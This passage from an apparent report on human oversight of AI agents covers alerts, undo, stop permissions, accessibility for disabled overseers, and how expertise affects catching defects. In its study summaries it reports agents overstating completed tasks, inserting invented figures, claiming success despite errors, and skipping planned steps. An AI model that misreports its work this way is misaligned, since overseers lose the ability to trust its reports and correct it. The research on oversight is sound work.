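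People respond faster to alerts they can hear or feel than to purely visual ones. In direct comparisons, sound and vibration each cut response times by 1.41 seconds, although at most five studies tested each. A statistical model based on all 129 studies found smaller effects. In a typical urgent situation, it estimated an average response time of 2.66 seconds without an audible alert, 2.15 with one, and 1.80 with vibration added. Visual alerts had no significant effect in the model.

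In direct comparisons, drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend prioritizing driver preparation and training over new kinds of alert.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Six studies compared younger and older groups directly, in one case with average ages of 23 and 67. Older people generally react more slowly, but they may drive more cautiously or get less absorbed in other activities. Few participants were very old, so age could still matter, and Zhang and colleagues call for studies of drivers over 80. They did not analyse disability.

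These averages probably make takeovers look easier than they are. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and drivers who never responded didn't count towards the average. A quick response can also be a bad one. In several studies, drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

These times don't apply to agents. A driver is already at the controls and can see the road, while an agent's overseer may be in another building and may have to read a trace before doing anything useful. Saving 1.4 seconds matters little if the overseer needs two minutes to reach the right computer. Sound or vibration could still save much more time than that, because a person working in another window may not notice a visual alert at all.

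Practicing stops is probably worth borrowing as well. An overseer who has stopped a harmless test run will know where the control is and what it leaves running, which Yue had to discover during the emergency. Stopping the agent first and taking over later also avoids some of the haste that leads drivers to brake too hard, as long as the agent has a safe state to stop in.

### Undoing what the agent did

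An undo control can only restore what the system saved before the mistake. The simplest method is to put deleted files in a trash folder and keep earlier versions of edited ones. The checkpoints Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2025 let users return files to an earlier state, but they covered only the agent's direct edits, not changes made by shell commands. An undo button that silently skips some changes can mislead people, so it should list what it will not reverse.

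Later steps often depend on earlier ones, which makes partial undo difficult. If the office manager restores a deleted invoice, it will still be missing from the spreadsheet and the quarterly total will still be wrong. Returning everything to its state that morning would also erase the 400 correct new names and any changes colleagues have made since. A useful undo would group the agent's changes by purpose, so that the manager could reverse the deletions and the related spreadsheet entries but keep the new names.

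The agent also shouldn't be able to destroy the saved copies. Emptying the trash may seem like part of tidying a folder, but it would remove the only means of recovery. The system can prevent this by keeping the copies under a different account from the agent's.

An email sent to the wrong supplier cannot be undone, but the system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that an overseer can cancel them. It can hold payments and public posts in the same way. The delay does little harm when nobody is waiting for the message, but it protects only overseers who check the queue before the ten minutes are up.

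### Who is allowed to stop an agent

The person nearest a factory machine can press its emergency stop, but agent software often restricts who can stop an agent. According to the how-to site AllThings.How, OpenClaw ignores commands from anyone who is not on its list of permitted senders. A colleague in a shared chat who sees the office manager's agent deleting files might therefore type "/stop" with no effect. The site also warns that people confuse "/stop", which ends the agent's current session, with a separate command that shuts down the program the agent runs in. The second command requires access to the host computer.

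Such limits help prevent a prankster or an attacker from halting a business by stopping its agents. But a wrongful stop usually does less harm than failing to stop an agent when needed, particularly when the system saves the agent's place and records who stopped it. It would therefore make sense to let many people stop an agent and only a few restart it. The ISO rule that a reset must be deliberate is consistent with this.

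A mistaken stop also does less harm when it is narrow. With MuleSoft's kill switch, an operator can stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an extreme emergency, everything in a company's account. MuleSoft says this removes a reason to hesitate when the signs of trouble are ambiguous. But it also gives the operator another decision to make under pressure, and someone who stops only the session when the whole agent is at fault will have to make a second stop. An organisation could let every employee halt the agent they are looking at with one press, and reserve the company-wide stop for trained staff. It would then need one of those staff on duty whenever agents are running.

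## Overseeing agents with a disability

Permission to stop an agent is of little use to someone who can't reach the stop button or can't tell that the agent is waiting for an answer. Disabled people often have this problem with current agent software, particularly when approving or checking something. Many still want to use agents, because agents let some of them do work they couldn't do before. Nearly all the evidence concerns people who are blind or have low vision.

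### How a screen reader handles a changing screen

A sighted overseer can read an agent's plan and still notice a dialog box that opens beside it. A screen reader presents one piece of the screen at a time. Its user navigates with the keyboard, using the arrow keys to move line by line, Tab to reach the next control, and shortcuts to jump to the next heading or button. A blind developer quoted in *The Impact of Generative AI Coding Assistants on Developers Who Are Visually Impaired* (Flores-Saviaga, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2025) explained that screen readers "work sequentially and not parallel".

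This is manageable on a static page, because the user can remember where things are, but an agent's display changes while the user is reading it. Text streams in a few words at a time as the model produces it, altering the passage that the screen reader is halfway through. In a terminal, a spinner (the small animation that shows a program is busy) often consists of ordinary characters, so the screen reader may read out every change. Many terminal programs also redraw the screen to update a status line, which can pull the view away from the text the user was reading.

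Users can also type into the wrong window if keyboard focus, the place on the screen that receives their keystrokes, jumps there without warning. *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who typed a message for a coding assistant into an open file by mistake.

A sighted person can ignore a spinner and keep reading, but an announcement that the agent is still working cuts off the sentence that someone who relies on speech output is hearing, because they have only one stream of speech. One of Chen and colleagues' participants had to replay the same sentence after each announcement.

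### What users report

In *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, Haque and Csallner (2026) searched the public issue trackers and forums of five coding tools: GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode. A keyword search found 2,652 candidate reports, and they kept the 600 that three language models all classified as being about visual accessibility. In a manual check of 50 of these, 47 were clearly about it. The models disagreed about another 413 reports, and the researchers found that 11 of the 25 they checked were relevant. If that share holds for all 413, the study left out roughly 180 relevant reports.

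Software then grouped the 600 reports by topic, and the researchers read 50 from each group:

- **Screen readers and other assistive technology (262 reports).** Examples include unlabelled controls, chat answers that users couldn't find, and speech garbled by constant updates.
- **Colour and contrast (215 reports).** Text blended into its background, or the user's instructions looked the same as the agent's output.
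- **Text size and layout (90 reports).** Chat panels ignored the user's font settings, or enlarging the text hid other parts of the screen.

The other 33 reports fitted none of these groups.

Many of the problems only slow people down, but some prevent oversight altogether. In some dialogs, keyboard focus moved away before the user could reach the permission buttons. Other approval dialogs had too little contrast between text and background. A colour-blind developer struggled to tell added lines from removed ones in a diff, and so could miss an unwanted deletion. A Codex user with a visual impairment could not tell when the agent had finished, so they regularly copied the terminal's contents into a text editor and had them read aloud to check for changes.

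An overseer may be able to read an agent's work but not act on it. VS Code has an "accessible view", which presents an answer as plain text. One user could read a block of generated code there but had to close the view and find the code again to insert it. An overseer who wants to reject a change needs the reject button in the same place as the text. Haque and Csallner recommend that accessible versions of the output keep the controls for applying, rejecting and inspecting it.

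The mix of complaints depended on the tool. Screen-reader problems made up 92 per cent of the grouped reports about Copilot. Colour and contrast accounted for 55 per cent of those about Claude Code and 54 per cent of those about OpenCode, which people mostly use in a terminal. For Cursor, text size and layout accounted for 40 per cent, and colour and contrast for 38 per cent. Codex, which runs in a terminal, an editor and a desktop app, had a more even mix.

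These reports don't show how common a problem is or which tool is worst. People file a report only if they can use the tool well enough to notice the problem, know where to write and take the trouble. Those who can't use a tool at all may leave without reporting anything. Five people filed 44 per cent of the Copilot reports, so the mix of problems may reflect what a few dedicated testers were looking for. One user of NVDA, a popular screen reader, preferred Cursor's AI but felt forced to use Copilot because it was more accessible. The tool with the largest share of screen-reader complaints may therefore be one of the better ones for screen-reader users.

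The trackers are also a poor guide to what developers have fixed. About 87 per cent of the reports on both Copilot and Claude Code were closed by the time of the study, but automated accounts had closed 74 per cent of all the Claude Code reports. Maintainers had commented on only 4 per cent of the Claude Code reports, compared with 66 per cent of those for Copilot. Even when a report is marked "completed", the barrier may still exist.

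### What the accessibility guidelines cover

The World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main technical standard for accessible websites, and many accessibility laws refer to them. Most of the reported failures match a criterion in version 2.2.

| Failure | WCAG criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No signal that the agent has finished or needs an answer | 4.1.3 Status Messages | Assistive technology can present the message without the user moving focus to it |
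| Focus leaves a dialog before the user reaches the permission buttons | 2.1.1 Keyboard and 2.4.3 Focus Order | The keyboard can operate every function, and focus moves in an order that makes sense |
| Only colour separates added from removed lines | 1.4.1 Use of Color | Something else, such as a plus or minus sign, also marks the difference |
| Faint text in an approval dialog | 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | A contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1, or 3 to 1 for large text |
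| Enlarged text hides the controls | 1.4.4 Resize Text | Text can double in size without loss of content or function |
| A time limit runs out before the user has heard the prompt | 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable | The user can turn off, adjust or extend the limit, with some exceptions |

Contrast is the easiest of these to test, because WCAG defines it with a formula:

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

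L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Dark grey text with a luminance of 0.09 has a ratio of 1.05 / 0.14 = 7.5 on a white background, which passes easily. On a black background the ratio is 0.14 / 0.05 = 2.8, which fails. A developer who fixes the text colour and tests it only on white won't notice that it is hard to read in a dark terminal. Many of the complaints Haque and Csallner read were about fixed colours like this.

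The failures they describe didn't include time limits, but time limits matter for oversight. In the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, the software fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. An interface can meet WCAG's timing criterion by letting users extend a limit to at least ten times its default, which here would be five minutes. WCAG makes an exception where the limit is essential or belongs to a real-time event, and a weapons system might qualify. The exception would be much harder to justify for an office agent that sends an email unless somebody objects within 30 seconds.

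The guidelines fit terminals less well than web pages. The status-message criterion applies only to content written in a markup language such as HTML, so a terminal agent that prints plain text could finish without any signal and still comply with its wording.

A larger gap is that WCAG covers whether people can perceive and operate an interface, but not whether it gives them enough information to judge an action. A prompt that reads "Delete 14 files?" could meet every criterion in the table. A blind office manager could hear it, reach both buttons and still not know that one of the files is a genuine invoice.

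Reading everything aloud is too slow. At three seconds each, a list of 400 renamed invoices would take 20 minutes to hear, while a sighted person could skim it in far less time. A summary such as "400 files renamed, 14 duplicates deleted" takes a few seconds but omits the files' dates. A better spoken summary would probably begin with the exceptions, such as a pair of supposed duplicates with different dates, and let the listener ask for more.

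*Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) tests whether language models can give this kind of account. The benchmark has 225 tasks in which an agent must explain each step to someone who can't see the screen. The explanation must match the current state of the interface, and the agent must not claim a change before it is observable. In 43 of the tasks, the agent must also stop for approval before an important final action, such as sending a payment. The best of three models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded in 44 per cent of the 25 tasks tried, and Patapati describes its explanation scores as poor.

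No blind people took part in the test, so the scores measure whether an explanation is accurate and relevant, not whether a listener could use it to catch a wrong action. Sighted people, for example, approved flawed work because the agent's steps sounded sensible.

### What blind and low-vision programmers gain and lose

Chen and colleagues studied 16 programmers who use screen readers, 13 of them totally blind. Each had a tutorial on GitHub Copilot, spent about an hour on a programming task, and then used Copilot in their own work for two weeks. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues watched ten visually impaired developers write and debug a small program with Copilot in 90-minute sessions.

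Participants in both studies were mostly enthusiastic. They liked handing over dull work such as writing documentation, and one compared himself to a pilot monitoring the course of a plane that largely flies itself. A blind programmer who had mostly avoided visual design used Copilot to build an interface, sent it screenshots to inspect, and then asked a sighted colleague to check the result. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026), five blind and low-vision people with technical experience used a coding agent to create 37 camera-based tools. Some of the tools met needs that no commercial product did, such as identifying an Uber.

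Supervising the assistant was harder than instructing it. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study spent nearly 12 of their 44 minutes of programming reviewing the assistant's work, more than they spent on any other activity. Only one of the 16 met every requirement of the task. Sighted engineers who tried the tasks beforehand mostly needed 20 to 40 minutes, but they all had more than five years' professional experience, and many of the participants were new to this kind of assistant, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the interface.

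The clearest interface failure involved approval prompts. When Copilot wanted to run a command, the screen reader announced "Action required: Run command in terminal". The regular "Progress" announcements then continued, as though the agent were still working. One participant asked whether to run the command now and what the command was. The interviewer had to keep explaining what was on the screen, and another participant said, "You are my accessibility feature."

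People also missed errors because the evidence was in a different part of the screen. In one session, the chat reported success while the terminal showed an error, and the participant didn't know until the interviewer pointed it out. Two others asked Copilot to copy results from the terminal into a report, and it inserted invented figures. To find this out, they had to switch between two windows and remember the numbers, whereas a sighted person could have put the windows side by side.

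An awkward review screen can make people stop reviewing. One participant found it so hard to read changes in another assistant, Cline, that he often accepted them automatically and then tested the result, which made it harder to notice what had changed. The screen causes this behavior, so rest or training wouldn't fix it, even though it looks like approval fatigue.

Screen-reader users can approve an AI's suggestion by accident. Many of them move around a program with the Tab key, which also accepts suggestions in Copilot. In a study by Flores-Saviaga and colleagues, a blind developer wondered whether he had just accepted one. A log would record an accidental acceptance as a decision to approve. Another developer, who magnifies part of the screen, missed suggestions because they appeared outside the enlarged area.

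Participants found ways to regain some control. During the first session, they mostly used Agent mode, in which Copilot edits files and runs commands by itself. After two weeks, 12 of the 15 participants in the follow-up said they often used Ask mode, which changes no files without explicit confirmation, and 10 said they often used Agent mode. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a growing desire for control. The comparison is imperfect because the first session's data count uses during a set task and the follow-up's count people, but participants' comments support that interpretation. One said he was never sure he had checked everything Agent mode had changed.

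Copilot had an undo button, but many participants didn't know it existed. It was attached to the user's own earlier message, which few people go back to. One participant had asked Copilot to undo its changes. This seemed to work, but the repair depended on the same model that had made the mistake.

No single display suited everyone. Some participants liked short sounds that marked added and deleted lines, while others couldn't remember which was which. Automatically reading answers aloud was convenient for short replies but tiring for long ones. Many preferred the plain-text view because it was simple, but it sometimes left out which files had changed, which an overseer needs to know. Several of Flores-Saviaga and colleagues' participants wanted breaks from the constant suggestions (the researchers call these breaks "AI timeouts"), and one turned off speech altogether to think.

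Turning off speech also silences any warning. Chen and colleagues suggest a "do not disturb" setting that interrupts only when the person has to act, and a shortcut for checking the agent's status at any time. The same group later built an assistant with a similar shortcut that summarises the current window and the position of the focus (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Struggle to Success*). Twelve screen-reader users completed more unfamiliar computer tasks with the assistant than with their usual sources of help, and found the work less frustrating. They were operating the software themselves, so the benefit for supervising an agent remains untested.

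### An agent that pauses for choices

Agents can also make choices without their users knowing. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, gave four blind and low-vision people a browser agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had done only 189 correctly. In 113 of the other 295, it had plainly failed to carry out the instruction. In the remaining 182, the user had left something open, for example by asking for a flight without giving a date, and the agent had filled the gap without asking. Interviews about a sample of tasks suggested that in 95 per cent of such cases the participants hadn't realised there were several options.

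One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. A sighted shopper would have seen them on the page.

Peng and colleagues built Morae to stop at such moments. At each step, a language model receives the user's request, the page's code, a screenshot of the page, and the actions taken so far. It first identifies critical actions, which either involve the user's preferences or reveal information needed to judge whether there is a choice to make. Sorting the drinks by price would be a critical action because the tie is visible only after sorting.

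The model then writes itself questions, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers each with "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important". A single "yes" sets an ambiguity indicator, A, to 1. A second indicator, I, is 1 if the agent has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. Together they determine what happens next:

| Situation | What Morae does |
|---|---|
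| Critical actions remain | Carries them out |
| A = 1 and I = 0 | Collects more detail, such as flavours and ratings |
| A = 1 and I = 1 | Pauses and asks the user |
| A = 0 | Continues with the plan |

When it pauses, Morae plays a distinctive tone and creates a small form with headings, labels and buttons that a screen reader can navigate.

The researchers tested the agent's pausing on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. Precision, the share of pauses that came at the right point, was 59.7 per cent. Recall, the share of necessary pauses that the agent made, was 69.8 per cent. Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, had almost the same precision, at 58.7 per cent, but lower recall, at 59.1 per cent.

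Morae's better recall came with more needless interruptions. It succeeded in 65.6 per cent of the tasks that needed a pause, compared with Operator's 50.8 per cent, but in only 44.8 per cent of those that didn't, compared with Operator's 55.5 per cent. The published rates imply that Morae paused unnecessarily in about 49 of those 128 tasks, and Operator in about 28. Over a working day, unnecessary pauses could cause the same fatigue as too many approval prompts. Missed pauses are more worrying, because a user who relies on the agent to point out every choice has no reason to check for choices when it doesn't pause.

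Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each of three agents: Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent that Morae is based on.

| Average result | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 9 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preference | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time taken | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |
| Self-rated awareness of the results (1–7) | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

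All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it took about 50 per cent longer than Operator. The extra time would reduce the number of agents one person could supervise, but users spent much of it making decisions that the other agents had made for them.

Pausing was only one reason for the improvement. Morae also gave audio feedback after each action and, on request, had a second model check the result. Operator ran in a remote browser and streamed pictures of it, which a screen reader can't read, so its users were at a disadvantage however often it paused. The ratings measure how aware people felt, and Peng and colleagues didn't test whether people noticed Morae's mistakes. Even with Morae, more than a third of the tasks failed.

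One participant was happy to let the agent continue but thought other blind users might want more pauses, and suggested letting each person choose. Peng and colleagues propose scoring how necessary a pause is, with a threshold that depends on the user and the task. A payment would be much more likely to trigger a pause than scrolling down a page.

### Three weeks of everyday use

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in ordinary office work. Eight blind people used OLLA, an agent with a screen-reader-friendly interface, on their own computers for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, mostly in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote.

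The agent ran on GPT-5 and fully completed 52.5 per cent of the commands. It made some progress on another 34 per cent and none, or the wrong kind, on the rest. Four other models, tested later on the same commands, completed between 38 and 48.5 per cent.

Partly finished work is probably the hardest kind of failure for a blind overseer to catch, because something has changed and the result sounds plausible. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, the agent sometimes changed only the font. A sighted user would probably see this at once, but a screen-reader user has to check the formatting deliberately. When asked to save a document as a PDF, the agent opened the right menu and chose the format but never pressed the final button. It also once reported that Word had no option for custom margins, although Word has one.

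OLLA gave audio feedback after each action and again when the agent judged the task complete. Because the second signal depended on the agent's judgement, it could come too early or not at all. In one case, the agent kept adding new sheets to an Excel file because it failed to detect that it had finished.

The 52.5 per cent figure measures the agent's performance, which four annotators judged afterwards from screenshots and logs. The study doesn't show how many of these errors the participants noticed. Newer models presumably succeed more often, which would help with the work itself, but the remaining errors would be rarer and so, as Bainbridge's account of monitoring suggests, harder to stay alert for.

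Participants limited some of the risk by choosing what to delegate. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying a type of task after it failed several times. In interviews, they said they wanted the agent to explain its plans and ask for missing information. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Several also wanted help without automation, such as a description of an unfamiliar menu or the steps for doing a task themselves. Someone who has learned to do a task with a screen reader would also be better able to check an agent's attempt at it.

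### Other disabilities

There is far less evidence about overseers with motor, hearing, cognitive or learning disabilities, or about neurodivergent overseers, such as autistic people and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The user studies of Copilot, Morae and OLLA recruited only people with visual impairments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they included nobody with a cognitive impairment. Peng and colleagues leave to future work both simpler text for people with cognitive disabilities and adjustable controls for people with motor impairments.

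The most direct evidence on motor disabilities is one type of complaint in Haque and Csallner's reports, about some tools that show action buttons only when the mouse pointer is over them. A person who controls the computer by voice can't ask for a button without knowing it is there.

Frequent approval prompts are also likely to be a much greater burden for people who can't press a button quickly. Someone who needs 40 seconds to reach a button with a single switch would spend about 67 minutes a day answering 100 prompts, not counting reading time, while someone who needs two seconds would spend about three minutes. The first person has a much stronger reason to turn prompts off, so reducing unnecessary prompts would improve their safety more than the second person's.

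Deaf and hard-of-hearing overseers may miss the sounds that help blind overseers. Copilot plays a continuous sound while it works, and Morae plays a tone when the user needs to make a decision. Any such signal needs a visible equivalent, and vibration could serve people who can neither see nor hear the signal. One of Morae's blind users also asked for vibration. Vibration sped up responses in the driving studies, but nobody seems to have tested it with deaf people who supervise agents.

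Simpler wording might help people with cognitive or learning disabilities, but it could remove details they need. "Remove duplicates?" is easier to read than two file names and two dates, but only the dates show that the files aren't duplicates. A prompt such as "These two bills are from different months. Delete one?" is simple and includes that information. Hossain and colleagues' results with prompts that state an action's effect make this approach promising, but they didn't report results for people with cognitive or learning disabilities.

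Little is known about which interface designs suit neurodivergent overseers. Quiet periods and status on demand, which some blind programmers wanted, might suit a person with ADHD who loses track of their work after each interruption. Another person with the same diagnosis might need regular prompts to keep their attention on the agent. Until someone tests this, employers would do better to let each overseer choose how and when routine messages arrive than to set up the interface according to a diagnosis. Whatever settings an overseer chooses, the interface should still require their approval for irreversible actions.

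## How expertise, background and working style change what overseers catch

Overseers who can all read the same screen and use its controls can still differ in whether they notice that an agent has wrongly deleted an invoice. The best evidence so far suggests that knowing the work helps people catch errors, but practice with agents may not. The evidence on thinking styles is weaker. Research on people's backgrounds is mostly about those who rate chatbot answers, which is a different job from supervising an agent.

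### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had silent defects, which passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing in their work.

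Participants readily found the visible faults but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they gave 4 or 5 out of 5 for their confidence that the solution met every requirement. People who had fixed the defect were barely more confident than people who had missed it, so an employer would learn little by asking overseers whether they are sure.

In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, and neither would a test with cancelled charges. But a test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would show a balance of $50 instead of zero. Anyone who understands billing could think of that test without reading the code.

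Most people who missed a defect had done some checking of their own:

| How far the overseer got | Silent defects, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
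| Fixed it | 28 |

Better displays could help with some of these failures, for instance by listing requirements that no check has covered. They would help less in the five cases where the evidence was already on the screen.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair. On the successful tasks, they also spent 62 per cent of the time not typing, compared with 43 per cent on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats clicks and keystrokes as signs of attention could therefore underrate the best overseers.

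Participants caught 10 of 36 defects in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their results. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but they were better at recognising a defect. Feedback may have taught them where to look, although practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement.

### How long a warning lasts

Several participants said that a visible failure had made them more suspicious of the agent. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly revives people's attention and that a single success may be enough for it to lapse again.

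The result is fragile because only six people contributed to the group of 11, and the breakdown seems to be one catch short. The two groups' catches, 12 and 1, add up to 13, but the paper's overall rate of 40 per cent for defects that followed a visible failure implies 14 of 35. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18 per cent.

People who met silent defects before the visible failure resolved 39 per cent of them. If a warning simply wore off, people who had a correct task between the visible failure and the silent defect should have done about as well, but they did far worse. The difference between the two groups remained statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it, though chance or the particular six people still might.

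Even so, the result is a reason to time alerts carefully. A general warning at 9 a.m. that agents make mistakes has probably lost its effect by the time the agent deletes an invoice at 11. If an alert appeared with the deletion instead, its effect wouldn't need to last. But this experiment used real failures, and people may respond less to a message that says a failure is possible.

### Knowing the work and knowing the tool

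Programmers who rated their Python skill higher resolved a larger share of silent defects: 16.7 per cent among the six beginners, 39.1 per cent among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1 per cent among the seven advanced ones. The trend was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.041). The beginners resolved two defects in total and the advanced programmers eight, so one more catch by a beginner would have raised that group's rate to 25 per cent. Even if each result is treated as independent, the plausible range is roughly 5 to 45 per cent for beginners and 33 to 79 per cent for advanced programmers.

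Participants who often delegated long tasks to AI were neither more thorough nor better at resolving defects than the others. The study also found no association with gender, but with 23 men, 12 women and one non-binary person, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The choice of task mattered at least as much as skill, since the resolution rate ranged from 8 per cent for the hardest defect to 75 per cent for the billing defect.

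A much larger study also suggests that knowledge of the task matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task. By this definition, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert at a reconciliation script if they know the rules it must follow and notice the case it gets wrong at month-end, while a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner.

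Sessions with novices ended in "verified success" 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for intermediate users and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of troubled sessions without any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and others 29 per cent.

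This is encouraging for the office manager, who knows how suppliers bill but may not know how to program. However, the study measures whether sessions succeed, not whether people catch errors. Passing tests count as evidence of success, so a session with a defect the tests miss could easily qualify. The expertise rating is also partly circular, because it depends in part on whether the user tends to correct Claude, so catching mistakes by itself makes someone look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and month, but that doesn't remove the circularity.

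The two studies are compatible if different defects take different knowledge to catch. An overseer who knows the billing rules can notice a missing refund, but may miss a fault in how the program handles simultaneous requests if they can't read the code. An organisation might therefore catch more defects by pairing an accountant with a programmer than by appointing whoever uses agents most often.

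### What experienced users do differently

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

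Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve actions one by one and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says that experienced users intervene only slightly more often than new ones.

Both descriptions are accurate, because the interruption rate nearly doubles but starts low. The change in approval settings might account for the whole increase. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people interrupted only in fully auto-approved sessions, and that these had as many turns as other sessions. New users would then interrupt in 5 / 20 = 25 per cent of the turns in those sessions and experienced users in 9 / 40 = 22.5 per cent, so experienced users would be watching no more closely than new users who had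 chosen the same setting.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others happened because the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. These data don't measure how many mistakes people missed. People who reached 750 sessions and those who stopped after 20 may also have differed from the start.

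The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most subscription plans, so a new user who never approves individual actions may just have kept the default settings. A similar study today would need another way to recognise growing trust.

### The shortcuts of professional developers

The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. They usually gave the agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards, noticing trouble mainly through rough signs such as an unusually long run. This makes it less likely that every experienced user who turns off approval prompts monitors the agent closely instead, although the interviews covered far fewer people than the usage data.

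The developers took four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They relied on passing tests, treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent in unfamiliar areas.

The shortcut about plans is risky because the coding agents Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas may be worse, because people then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer who had to review an unfamiliar software library said, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

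One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing answers can reveal mistakes that only one agent makes, but if both learned the same outdated rule, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The office manager would have the same problem if two agents both matched invoices by supplier and amount.

Developers didn't use these shortcuts everywhere. One developer working on a large existing system read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues therefore call the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair for the prototype, but the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Most of the participants had at least seven years' programming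 experience and worked at well-resourced companies. People with less experience probably have fewer alternatives to these shortcuts.

An interface could show overseers the limits of a shortcut, for example by displaying "no test covers refunds" beside "all tests pass". It could also suggest a second reviewer when the agent uses a language or library the overseer has never worked with, although it would need some record of what the overseer knows.

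### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to interrupt the shortcut with cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people engage with a problem before they can accept an answer. Medicine used them long before AI assistants, for example by requiring doctors to name an alternative diagnosis. But they may mostly help people who already enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

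*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested both ideas with a simulated AI and 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and picked a lower-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. The AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some designs immediately showed its suggestion and an explanation, and one of these also showed a confidence score. The three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

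When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start found the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those with a forcing design and 49 per cent for those with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy.

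Buçinca and colleagues then split participants at the median score for need for cognition. These are the results for questions where the AI was wrong:

| Outcome | High need for cognition: shown at once | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: shown at once | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got the ingredient and the replacement right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
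| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

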